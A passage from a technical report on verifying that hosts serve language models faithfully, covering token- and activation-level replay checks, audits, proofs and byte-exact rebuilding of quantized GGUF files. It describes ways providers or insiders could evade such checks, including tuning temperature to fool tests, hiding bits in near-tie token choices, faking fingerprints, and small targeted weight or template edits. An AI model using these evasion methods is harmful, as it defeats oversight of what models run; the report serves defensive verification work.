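The seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test that needs no seed uses *cross-entropy*, which measures how improbable the provider's tokens are according to the reference model. This test needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect problems such as quantization, and it is easier to evade. Quantization makes improbable tokens somewhat more common, so the researchers lowered the temperature of the quantized model (to 0.89 for 4-bit Llama) until its average cross-entropy looked normal. Detection by cross-entropy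 then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

### Five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so a verifier can test a public host of an open-weight model without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues sent the same 2,000 prompts to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They compared the hosts' scores with those of four copies they ran themselves: one in bf16, one in FP8, one with an FP8 KV cache and one in 4 bits.

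Groq's score fell between the bf16 copy and the copy with an FP8 KV cache, which fits the near-bf16 service it advertises. SiliconFlow, which advertises FP8, scored close to the FP8 copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. From the answers, the researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older Llama prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. They did not find a cause for Hyperbolic's divergence.

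A high score in this test therefore shows that the host is running something different from the reference, but not that the host's answers are worse. A low score is reassuring only about requests at temperature zero, since a dishonest host could run the proper model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs a host that accepts a seed with each request and discloses how it turns the seed into noise. vLLM already accepts seeds, and its sampling code is public.

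The experiments also leave out *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch how a verifier could check one version of it if the server recorded which tokens the large model accepted, but did not test this.

### How honest noise widened the band

The verifier has to decide how large an average margin to accept. Karvonen and colleagues pooled the scores of several honest configurations and flagged only providers whose scores fell outside that range. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this cost almost nothing, because every honest variant looked much the same. Qwen3-30B-A3B was very different:

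| Configuration of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Matching tokens | Average margin | Margin exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 | Tokens the verifier would have excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: one H200 (reference) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Honest: four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.11% |
| Honest: four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.12% |
| Honest: one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.11% |
| Honest: HuggingFace software | 95% | 0.06 | 5.24 | 0.24% |
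| Wrong: temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.40% |
| Wrong: FP8 KV cache | 96% | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.40% |
| Wrong: 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 3.07 | 1.14% |

The honest HuggingFace runs had larger margins than the runs with 4-bit weights. The researchers had matched HuggingFace's sampling procedure to vLLM's, so the difference must come from the forward pass. They do not know whether the mixture-of-experts design or the software caused it. Near ties between experts are a plausible cause, since the two smaller models have no experts and showed no such spread.

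A band this wide can hide small errors. When the verifier and the provider both used one H200, the test reliably detected even the temperature error within a few thousand tokens. After the researchers pooled all the vLLM configurations, the test could no longer reliably detect that error at a 1% false positive rate, and it also missed the sampling bug that chose between the top two tokens. Adding the HuggingFace runs made the FP8 KV cache hard to detect as well.

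The test could still find 4-bit weights in every pool, although HuggingFace's average margins were larger. This is probably because the 4-bit model was almost five times as likely as HuggingFace to choose a token that the verifier would have excluded (last column of the table). Each of those tokens gets the maximum margin, but the averages in the table leave them out.

The verifier can recover some of the lost sensitivity by combining the margins differently. Averaging works well for a fault that affects every token slightly, such as quantization, but it dilutes a fault that affects a few tokens badly. For the sampling bug, Karvonen and colleagues set all but the largest 0.01% of margins to zero before averaging, and then detected the bug perfectly in batches of 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such detectors side by side. But each additional detector adds false alarms, so the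 verifier would have to raise every detector's threshold to keep the total down.

### Who decides what counts as noise

Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main results because they considered noise on the scale of an FP8 KV cache too large to accept as harmless. That choice is reasonable, but they applied it inconsistently. They kept the single A100 in the pool, although it had the same average margin as the FP8 KV cache and more extreme margins at the top end. For everyday use, they also suggest calibrating on a deliberate disturbance, such as an FP8 KV cache, and treating anything up to that level as benign. A verifier who followed this advice would approve a provider that secretly used an FP8 KV cache, one of the wrong configurations that the test was designed to catch.

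Statistics cannot determine where the limit should be. A provider with the HuggingFace setup could fairly call itself honest, since those runs used the right weights at the right precision, but a customer who had evaluated the model in vLLM could fairly object that 5% of the tokens had changed. Karvonen and colleagues leave the decision to the end user, but few users could say what average margin they would accept. Providers understand their systems better, but they benefit from a loose limit.

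A third party can also set the limits. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial endpoints, compares each endpoint's token probabilities on 1,024 prompts with those of the developer's own service and converts the difference into a score out of 100. It labels an endpoint "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "drifted" from 95 to 99.5, and "quantized or modified" below 95. It does not penalize a provider that discloses quantization in the product's name. This emphasizes disclosure, which a customer can understand more easily than a margin. But a score below 95 does not by itself justify the label "quantized or modified", since an old prompt format like the ones at Cerebras and DeepInfra could also produce a low score.

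Whoever sets the limit should do it before seeing the provider's results and should list the chips and software it covers. Otherwise, the verifier can loosen the limit to pass a favored provider or tighten it to fail another.

### Recording the configuration instead of tolerating it

A verifier who knows which chip and software produced each answer can use a separate, narrow band for each combination. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service with a stricter check, which requires bit-exact results. Two H100 machines ran 1,000 prompts, and the hashes of the prompts, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. Logits from an A100 differed from those of an H100 by about one part in ten million, which is enough to change a hash. EigenAI therefore uses a separate group of verifiers for each type of chip.

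In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that verifiers should not accept any tolerance band. He is worried about providers that cheat wherever they are unlikely to be caught, such as a country that has agreed to limit its AI development. Such a provider could hide messages in its choices between nearly tied tokens. If one token in 100 offers a free choice between two options, an answer of 1,000 tokens can carry 10 hidden bits, and every choice looks like rounding. The provider could also run undeclared work in the same batches.

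He found that ordinary vLLM and HuggingFace software gives bit-identical results when the chip type, software versions, quantization format, batch size and number of chips sharing each calculation are all the same. Two A100s from different cloud companies gave exactly the same results. The number of other requests in the batch affected the results, but their content didn't. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a server runs, so the batch size is the only extra number the provider would have to record for each forward pass. The only real randomness he found came from certain kernels used for integer-quantized models, because those kernels add numbers in whatever order the threads finish.

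Cankaya also ranked the sources of numerical difference by size. Quantization and numerical precision had the largest effect, followed by the software for attention and then the type of chip. Batch size and the number of chips mattered less. This broadly agrees with the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where changing the software had a larger effect than changing the chip.

The verifier does not need the provider's chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. He checked it on individual parts of Qwen3-4B and on one complete forward pass, which is a much smaller test than a large commercial model spread over many chips. Bit-exact replay also loses a major advantage of Token-DiFR, which can check a finished answer in one pass. Processing the answer in one pass rounds differently from generating it token by token, so the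 verifier would have to repeat every step at the recorded batch size.

### Fingerprints of the forward pass

A slightly wrong calculation usually still produces the right token, so comparing tokens is a coarse check. Such an error changes the model's activations even if the token is the same. A provider can therefore send a compact fingerprint of the activations with the answer, and the verifier can compare it with one computed from the trusted copy.

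*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least, while small values may be left over from large numbers that almost canceled out. To save space, it doesn't store the positions of these values. For example, if the two largest activations are 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7, the line y = 2x − 1 passes through both points, so the provider can send just the coefficients 2 and −1. The verifier finds the positions of the largest activations in its own calculation, puts 3 and 7 into the formula and gets 5 and 13 back. With 128 values, the line becomes a polynomial with 128 coefficients (in whole-number arithmetic, to avoid rounding), and the fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

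TOPLOC compares the exponent and the digits of each activation separately. It rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the activations with matching exponents differ too much on average. Across two types of chip and three kinds of attention software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. When a provider secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 exponents differed, even if the instruction was only to praise tacos.

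Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in the same experiments, so new chips or software could produce false alarms. They also found only a small difference between FP8 and bf16, so a single threshold loose enough to accept every honest setup may miss that kind of quantization.

Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced alongside Token-DiFR, compresses the activations differently. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random projection, which reduces thousands of activations to a few numbers, for instance 8 or 32. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if two sets of activations are far apart, their fingerprints usually are too. The verifier measures the distance

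d = ‖f − f̂‖

where f is the provider's fingerprint and f̂ is its own. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and about 16 were enough for an FP8 KV cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the same accuracy, the provider has to send 25% to 75% less data than with TOPLOC.

These experiments also show that AUC can be misleading. Activation-DiFR appeared to detect a wrong seed from 16 tokens with an AUC of 0.87, although the seed does not affect the forward pass. The honest pool mixed several types of hardware while every wrong configuration ran on a single H200, so the AUC evidently reflected the difference in hardware. The effect almost vanished in the strict version of the measure.

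Neither fingerprint can show that the model chose the words. A provider can write an answer with a small model, run the large model over the finished text once and send a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this provider would still have to run the forward pass it was trying to avoid. But that pass costs much less than generation. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, and the pass costs between a fifth and a third as much as generating the text with the large model, the provider still saves more than half. An insider who alters the sampling code and doesn't care about cost would also pass the fingerprint check. A verifier who wants to check both the calculation and the choice of words needs Token-DiFR as well.

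### What a verifier of a closed model would need

All of these methods require the weights, so only the developer of a closed model and its partners can use them. The verifier would also need the complete prompts, the sampling code and settings, and the seeds. A developer could use Token-DiFR to check its own servers, and this might catch a fault like Anthropic's sampling bug. Customers would still have to trust the developer to report the result accurately.

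In principle, a *zero-knowledge proof* solves this problem by letting a provider prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing private data such as the weights. But these proofs are slow to produce. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, a system called zkLLM needs 986 seconds for one stage of its work and 803 for another. For a 2,000-token answer, Ong and colleagues multiply these figures by 2,000 and get 23 days and 18 days. This may be far too pessimistic, since a provider could try to prove one pass over the finished answer instead of a separate pass for each token.

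The more recent *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) still reports about 5.4 hours to register a 70-billion-parameter model and 13.9 hours to produce a proof for each inference after that. The proof takes only 46 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, without the weights, but it covers just 5 of the 163 chunks into which the system divides the calculation. If a provider cheated in one chunk, and the five were chosen at random, the proof would have about a 3% chance of covering that chunk. Proof systems of this kind also usually require whole-number arithmetic, so if a provider serves a model in bf16, the proof would apply to a different version of it.

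Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, avoid most of the cost by checking very few requests. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. With every answer, it sends a hash of the logits (or of a short record of the top choices), which prevents it from changing them later.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, and asks for a proof only after receiving the answers.
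4. The provider reruns each audited request at full precision inside a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor whose owner cannot alter the calculation unnoticed. The rerun has to follow the same tokens and the same choices of experts as the original. The auditor sees only how far apart the two sets of logits were.

Guo and colleagues call the result the *logit distance distribution*. One distance they use is the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the served model gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the full-precision model gives them 45% and 55%, the distance is (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15.

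Large distances are rare when the provider serves the model honestly. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in bf16, 1.7% in FP8 and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced it. The auditor flags a request if the distance exceeds a limit at too many steps. This caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of FP8 requests, depending on the model and the type of question, and at least 42% of requests answered by a smaller model.

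Such low rates are enough to catch a provider that cheats often. Suppose it uses FP8 for 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those. An auditor who checks 3,000 requests a day and raises an alarm when at least four are flagged has about a 35% chance of an alarm each day, and almost certainly gets one within a month. Guo and colleagues estimate that the test flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest requests, so false alarms should be extremely rare. But they tested only thousands of requests, so they had to extrapolate this rate using a statistical model of extreme values.

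Recording the logits slows the service by 1% or less. A rerun takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but if the auditor checks one request in 100,000, reruns add less than 1% to the total work. The provider still influences the limits, because Guo and colleagues calibrate them by running the provider's deployed model and the quantized version they want to exclude. If the deployed model is unusually noisy during calibration, the accepted range will include that noise.

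IMMACULATE assumes that the provider cheats to save money or to overcharge, and does so on at least 10% of requests. A saboteur inside the company may have a different motive and alter far fewer answers. If an insider altered one answer in 10,000 at random, the auditor's 3,000 daily requests would receive an altered answer about every three days. Even if the test flagged every altered answer, four would fall on the same day only about once in ten years. An auditor who raised the alarm at the first flagged request would catch this insider in about four days on average, but would also raise up to one false alarm a month. If the insider altered only the answers to one particular customer, the auditor would never receive an altered answer.

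## Rebuilding published quantized files byte for byte

An auditor who samples answers can miss an insider who alters very few of them. A model file is easier to check because a verifier can compare the hash of the whole file with a published one. But many people who run open models on their own computers use quantized versions, often made by someone unconnected with the developer, and these don't match the developer's hash. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether an outsider could repeat the quantization and get the same bytes.

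Some developers now sign the models they release. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a file with a particular hash. The person who quantizes a model can sign the result too, but that signature only shows who the file came from, and someone who had altered the weights could also sign it. To connect the quantized file to the signed original, someone has to quantize the original again and compare the two quantized files.

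### What programmers already do

Ordinary software has the same problem. Most people install programs that someone else has compiled, meaning translated from readable source code into machine instructions. Reading the source code does not protect them if an attacker controls the machine that compiles it. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, attackers added malicious code to the company's product during compilation and reached several branches of the US government.

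The remedy Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) describe in *Reproducible Builds* is for several independent parties to compile the same source code and publish the hashes of their results, and for users to reject any download whose hash does not match. This works only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-by-bit identical copy (Reproducible Builds, *Definitions*).

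The most common obstacle is the date. If a compiler writes the current date into a program, a copy built tomorrow will differ from one built today. Debian, a free operating system, looks for such problems by building each package twice under conditions that differ as much as possible, with the second computer's clock set 18 months ahead. Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment* gives the general rule that anything that can vary should either be kept from affecting the output or be recorded. Debian records the exact versions of the source code and tools in a file for each package.

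Debian took more than a decade to get most of its packages to rebuild byte for byte. In May, Levsen's *reproduce.debian.net* (2026) reported that 97.2% of the packages in Debian's next release matched when rebuilt for ordinary 64-bit PCs. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages would have to be reproducible to enter the release.

### The census of 198 repositories

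Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The contents of a quantized GGUF file depend on:

- the full-precision weights;
- the recipe, which sets the numerical format of each tensor (one of the separate arrays of numbers that make up the weights);
- the *importance matrix*, an optional file of statistics from running the model on sample text, which shows the quantizer where accuracy matters most;
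- the tokenizer, prompt template and descriptive data packed into the same file;
- the build environment, meaning the release of llama.cpp, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

In August 2026, researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each, the researchers read the header of one representative file and checked whether the repository supplied everything needed to rebuild it. All 198 failed because none recorded the build environment.

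Part of this result was inevitable, because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the repositories' written descriptions. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of them came from two publishers who use standard templates. None named the compiler, the processor used for quantization or the relevant floating-point setting. The full-precision weights and any importance matrix were easier to find. They were available for 148 of the 198, or for 111 if the repository itself had to include a full-precision GGUF file.

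These files may still be reproducible despite the score of 0 out of 198, because an outsider can guess the unrecorded environment and confirm the guess if the rebuilt file has the same hash. A failed guess proves very little, since the file may be corrupt or the guess may be wrong. Liu and Tsai reproduced the representative files of three repositories by guessing. They attempted only a few, so the number that can be reproduced could be much higher.

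Comparing this zero with Debian's 97.2% would therefore exaggerate the difference, since Debian's figure counts successful rebuilds and the census counts repositories with complete records. The environment also may not affect every file. Liu and Tsai expect it to affect the 154 of 198 files whose formats are like those that changed in their tests, but they have not shown that it affects the other 44.

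### Trying to rebuild eight files

For the rebuilding trial, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories by the publisher bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each included the full-precision weights and the importance matrix and named the release of llama.cpp. They tried to rebuild two files from each, one in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M and one in the 8-bit format Q8_0. They compared only the tensors, because the quantizer also writes the importance matrix's path on the user's disk into the file.

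The table shows how many tensors matched. ARM processors are found in phones and recent Macs, and x86 processors in most other PCs.

| File | Tensors | x86, published information only | x86, with recipe | ARM, with recipe | ARM, with recipe and compiler setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
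| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

The published information was enough to rebuild only one of the eight files, and none of the Q4_K_M files. With the recipe and the compiler setting, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of the eight on x86 and five on ARM.

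The recipe was missing because "Q4_K_M" describes a standard mixture of formats, and the publisher had changed the mixture. In the Qwen3.5 models, some tensors stayed at 32 bits and others got 5, 6 or 8 bits instead of the standard number. The descriptions did not mention this, but an outsider can read each tensor's format from the header of the published file. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild the smallest model on x86 in all 23 formats the publisher offered. They reproduced all 23 files with the recipe but none from the format's name alone. Using the recipe also raised the number of matching tensors in a 4-bit file of IBM's Granite model from 263 to all 363.

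The recipe was enough to reproduce the files on x86, where the compiler used the necessary setting by default, but on ARM someone had to choose that setting. Even with that setting, one tensor in each of two Q8_0 files did not match. Some blocks in these tensors contain only zeros, so the quantizer divides zero by zero, and x86 and ARM processors convert the result to different stored codes. Both codes stand for zero, so the models are numerically identical, but the files' hashes differ.

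The file that Liu and Tsai could not reproduce in any attempt, the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B, came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapts its quantization code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. They tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting, and at most half the tensors matched. For a smaller model from the same release, four untampered rebuilds gave three different files, none of which matched the published one. The most likely explanation is that the publisher used a processor or compiler they did not try, but the evidence cannot rule out an altered file.

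An outsider also needs the publisher's own importance matrix. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same weights, sample text and software release. None of the 186 entries in their version was bit-identical to the original, although they typically differed by only about 0.005%. When Liu and Tsai quantized the model with their version, 141 of 335 tensors changed.

They had more success with the step before quantization, in which the publisher converts the developer's checkpoint into a full-precision GGUF file. They tested this on one repository and reproduced the file exactly, so in that case the check extends back to the developer's own weights.

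### How a compiler setting changes stored weights

The setting controls *floating-point contraction*, which lets a compiler combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. The combined instruction rounds only the final result, while separate instructions also round the product. For example, a computer might calculate 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 with three significant digits. The exact product is 1.0201. Separate instructions round it to 1.02 before subtracting, which gives zero. The combined instruction subtracts 1.02 from the exact product, which gives 0.0001.

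Such a small difference can affect the weights because of how the quantizer chooses its step sizes, or scales. For formats such as Q4_K_M, it tries several scales for each block and keeps the one that gives the smallest total error, rather than deriving the scale from the largest weight alone. If two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one it keeps.

Suppose the candidate scales are 0.100 and 0.101, and the block contains a weight of 0.352. With a scale of 0.100, the weight becomes 3.52, which rounds to 4 and is restored as 0.400. With 0.101, it becomes 3.49, which rounds to 3 and is restored as 0.303. The errors are nearly equal, at 0.048 and 0.049, but the stored weights are quite different. Rounding can change a word in much the same way when two tokens have almost equal scores.

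Liu and Tsai tested this by quantizing a 1.5-billion-parameter model into four formats on an ARM and an x86 computer. With default settings, the files matched only in Q8_0, which does not search for scales. With contraction switched off, the files matched in all four formats. The differences were not random, because each program produced the same file every time they ran it on the same computer.

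All the differing bytes were in the weights, so removing dates and file paths, which solves much of the problem for ordinary software, would not help. The difficulty also arises outside AI. *Reproducible floating-point results*, a 2025 paper for the committee that maintains the C++ programming language, notes that when a bank approves figures calculated on one platform, different results on another invalidate the approval.

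Switching contraction off everywhere appears to have almost no effect on model quality. Liu and Tsai measured *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). It rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. The standard error of the difference was 0.005, so there may have been no real loss of quality. They tested only one model, one format and one text, but such a small change in rounding is unlikely to do much more harm in other cases.

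A developer proposed this change to llama.cpp in July 2026, and it was still waiting for approval in September. Even if the project adopts it, publishers will still need to record which release they used, and the zero-filled blocks show that the type of processor can also affect the file's bytes.

### Can a verifier tell an honest rebuild from an altered file?

Until publishers standardize the setting, a rebuild may differ from the published file even if no one has tampered with either. A verifier could compare the weights and accept small differences, much as Token-DiFR accepts small margins between tokens. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering would go undetected with such a tolerance.

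In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Simulated tampering, which moved the stored 4-bit codes of randomly chosen weights up or down by one, typically changed a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much.

The verifier can therefore count the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Liu and Tsai compared two ARM builds that differed only in contraction, and could reliably detect tampering in a tensor once it affected 0.02% of the weights. This *detection floor* rose to 0.1% with noisier pairs of environments.

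A verifier who does not know how the publisher made the file has to allow for the noisiest plausible environment. Across five known pairs, honest rebuilds moved up to 0.19% of the model's weights past the 0.1 mark. Liu and Tsai set the limit at that level and detected every simulated attack that altered at least 0.2% of the weights. In this model, about 2 million changes could still go undetected. A verifier who knew which two environments to compare could reduce this to about 200,000, but each further environment the verifier has to accept could raise the number again.

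The evidence on false alarms is thin. None of the five honest pairs raised one, but only because Liu and Tsai set the limit at the highest value among them. They then tested one published file that they had not used to set the limit, and it passed. A verifier who checked thousands of files would need many more honest examples, from other models and environments, to know how often the test raises false alarms.

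Counting small changes also misses a few very large ones, so they added a second test based on the largest change in the whole model. In untampered files, that change never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations. Moving a single randomly chosen code as far as possible produced a change of at least 2.40. An untampered file produced in an unfamiliar environment could close that narrow gap.

These results apply to changes scattered at random, but a saboteur would choose edits deliberately. Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit could change one of the model's predictions without the statistic detecting it. They therefore use the statistic to measure the problem and recommend exact rebuilding as the defense. If every honest rebuild produces the same file, comparing hashes reveals any edit, however small or well placed.

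Under the proposal, the person who quantizes a model signs a list of everything that went into the file, including hashes of the full-precision weights and the importance matrix. Independent rebuilders then repeat the quantization and publish their results in a public log, where nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Ordinary users only need to check the log. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file, since anyone who doubts the report can repeat the calculation. A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs this way and comes with published evidence that different machines produce the same file.

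### Checking only part of the file

A verifier could save work by rebuilding a random sample of a file. GGUF's 4-bit formats store weights in groups of 256, called superblocks, which make natural units to check. If a file has N units, of which m have been altered, and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is approximately

P = 1 − e^(−km/N)

Suppose someone has altered 1,000 units out of 1,000,000. Each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one of them. After 3,000 checks, the chance of having missed them all is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has a 95% chance of catching the change. The number of checks rises steeply as the altered units become rarer:

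| Altered units among 1,000,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Spot checks would work well against the scattered changes that a tolerance band can hide. If 0.2% of the weights have changed at random, about 40% of the superblocks contain at least one changed weight, and checking six superblocks at random has a 95% chance of finding one of these. But this requires exact rebuilding, because if environments without tampering also produce different superblocks, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

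Sampling is a poor way to detect a small, targeted edit. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million superblocks, and if 100 of them were altered, the verifier would need to check roughly 800,000 to have a good chance of finding one. The verifier must also confirm that the original weights for each sampled superblock are genuine. If the developer has published only one hash for the whole file, the verifier has to download all 14 gigabytes to do this. Rebuilding everything is then simpler, and it avoids the risk that the sample misses the altered superblocks.

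### What a matching file cannot show

An exact match shows that someone quantized the stated weights in the stated way, but not that the weights were safe. If the developer, or someone with access to the developer's systems, prepared the weights so that harmful behavior appears only after quantization, a correct rebuild will reproduce that behavior. Levsen makes the same point about ordinary software, saying that building an insecure program reproducibly does not make it secure.

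The publisher also chooses several other ingredients. A rebuilder who uses the publisher's importance matrix can confirm that it was used to make the published file, but not that the publisher chose the sample text in good faith. The rebuilder also copies the recipe and prompt template from the file under examination, so a match doesn't show that those were chosen in good faith either. Someone could hide an instruction in the template without changing the weights, and the tensors would still match. Signing the template would show which version the publisher used, but a person would still have to read it to check for hidden instructions.

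Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp, which quantizes models on ordinary processors. They did not test GPTQ, AWQ or other methods that usually run on GPUs, where the order of addition may vary. If those methods cannot produce identical files, a verifier might have to rely on secure hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The verifier would then be trusting the hardware's maker instead of repeating the calculation.

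People who run a GGUF file on their own computers can check its hash just before loading it, but customers of a commercial host cannot, so they would still need to test the model's answers.

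## How a verifier can tell drift from tampering

A failed check shows a verifier that two answers or two files differ, but not why. The table compares the eight cases and lists the checks that would probably have caught each one. The last column is a judgment because, as far as is known, nobody ran most of these checks at the time. A *configuration log* is a dated record of the weights, software, chips, settings and prompts used to produce each answer.

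| Case | Cause | Symptom | Share affected | Time to discovery or fix | Checks likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt run 1,000 times | Batch size changed the order of addition | 80 different answers | 8 of 1,000 runs differed at the first split, most others later | Planned test | Replay at the recorded batch size; configuration log |
| Quantized models | Weights stored with fewer bits | Changed answers, sometimes with the same score | Every request to the quantized copy | Planned tests | Weight hash; replay; configuration log; black-box test (4-bit) |
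| Claude, August–September 2025 | Routing, corruption and sampling bugs | Weaker answers, Thai characters, lost top tokens | Routing: 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests; others unpublished | About 30, 8 and 10 days | Replay (corruption, sampling); configuration log (routing) |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Sampling bug, repeated summaries, older hardware | Language switches, lost details | Sampling bug: under 0.25% of sessions | About six weeks after complaints rose | Replay (sampling); benchmark (summaries, hardware); configuration log |
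| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Lower effort, deleted reasoning, length limit | Forgetfulness, weaker code | Unpublished | Effort: known from the start; others 15 and 4 days | Configuration log; broader benchmark |
| Outside hosts of open models | Prompt errors and missing features; many causes unknown | Different answers, invalid tool calls | 11 of 31 endpoints in 2024 | Unknown | Black-box test; replay |
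| Replay experiments | Errors that researchers introduced | Tokens the reference would not choose | Every answer; 1% of tokens for the sampling bug | 300 tokens for 4-bit weights, up to 5,000 for an FP8 KV cache | Replay |
| Rebuilt quantized files | Unrecorded recipe and compiler setting | Different bytes | 7 of 8 files, using published information only | First comparison | Weight hash (finds the mismatch); exact rebuild (explains it) |

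A weight hash would have revealed little in the three incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI because the weights were probably intact, except perhaps on the misrouted long-context servers. A complete configuration log would have covered the most causes, but someone still has to connect a log entry with a symptom. Anthropic at first failed to make that connection for its load-balancing change.

Even a public record can go unnoticed for months. johnzfitch's self-published timeline in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces one fault to a security change in Codex's command-line program, released on October 1, 2025. OpenAI's inquiry that month did not identify the change as a cause. The developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release. Tibo and his colleagues had evaluated that version and found no regression, presumably because their tests did not create the conditions that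 triggered the fault.

### Evidence for an innocent cause

Four findings make an innocent cause more likely: the difference in behavior varies with chip type, batch size or software version; it reappears on a trusted copy given the same fault; it began with a recorded change; and it ends when engineers undo that change. Each is weaker evidence if an insider can edit the logs or write a bug that looks like an honest mistake.

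Numerical drift depends on the configuration. If a difference appears on one type of chip for every customer, the chip or the software written for it is a good explanation. But an insider could produce the same pattern by installing altered code only on servers with that chip.

The verifier can learn more by comparing customers on the same chips. Rounding does not depend on who sent a prompt, so a difference that affects one customer but not others with similar prompts needs another explanation. That explanation may still not be tampering, since Anthropic's sticky routing concentrated a fault on some users, and in August 2026 OpenAI apparently restricted some accounts' access to certain models as a security measure.

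Reproducing a fault on a trusted copy gives the best evidence of how the fault works. When Thinking Machines Lab changed only the kernels, 80 different answers became one, which ties the variation to batching. But a planted bug would reproduce just as well, so reproducing a fault doesn't show whether it was deliberate. Failing to reproduce a fault proves little either way. Anthropic never reproduced its top-k fault on Sonnet 4 but still thinks the fault may have affected that model.

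A recorded change that coincides with the start of a problem is useful evidence if the record is trustworthy. An insider who controls the log can delete an entry, backdate one, or time the tampering to coincide with a large routine release. An *append-only log* kept by another organization makes deletion and backdating much harder, but an insider can still enter false information at the time of the change.

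The log entry also has to be detailed enough for someone else to use. Liu and Tsai discuss a draft standard that records a hash of the tool used to quantize a model. The hash identifies the program but does not describe how to build it, so a verifier on another platform cannot recreate an equivalent copy. The log would also need to record the source version, the compiler and its settings.

If rolling back a release ends a problem, something in that release probably caused it. But a release usually contains many changes, so the rollback may remove an insider's edit along with the innocent change that gets blamed. The insider could also withdraw a separate edit on the same day. To test this, the verifier can rebuild the withdrawn release from its recorded source and run it on an isolated server. If the problem does not return under the same conditions, the recorded source does not explain it.

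### Accidental in form, deliberate in intent

Even together, the four findings establish only which change caused the problem. There is no evidence that Anthropic's engineers meant harm when they removed the workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug. But if an engineer had known about the bug and removed the workaround anyway, the edit, the symptoms, the reproduction and the effect of the rollback would all have been the same. A verifier could tell the two cases apart only with evidence of what the engineer knew.

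Code review offers limited protection against tampering that looks like an ordinary bug. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning got past Anthropic's reviews and tests, and the same change made deliberately would presumably have got past them too.

An insider who notices a convenient fault may not have to change anything. They can decide not to report it, or dismiss complaints about it as noise. This does not count as tampering, because they leave the configuration as it was, but users still get the same bad answers.

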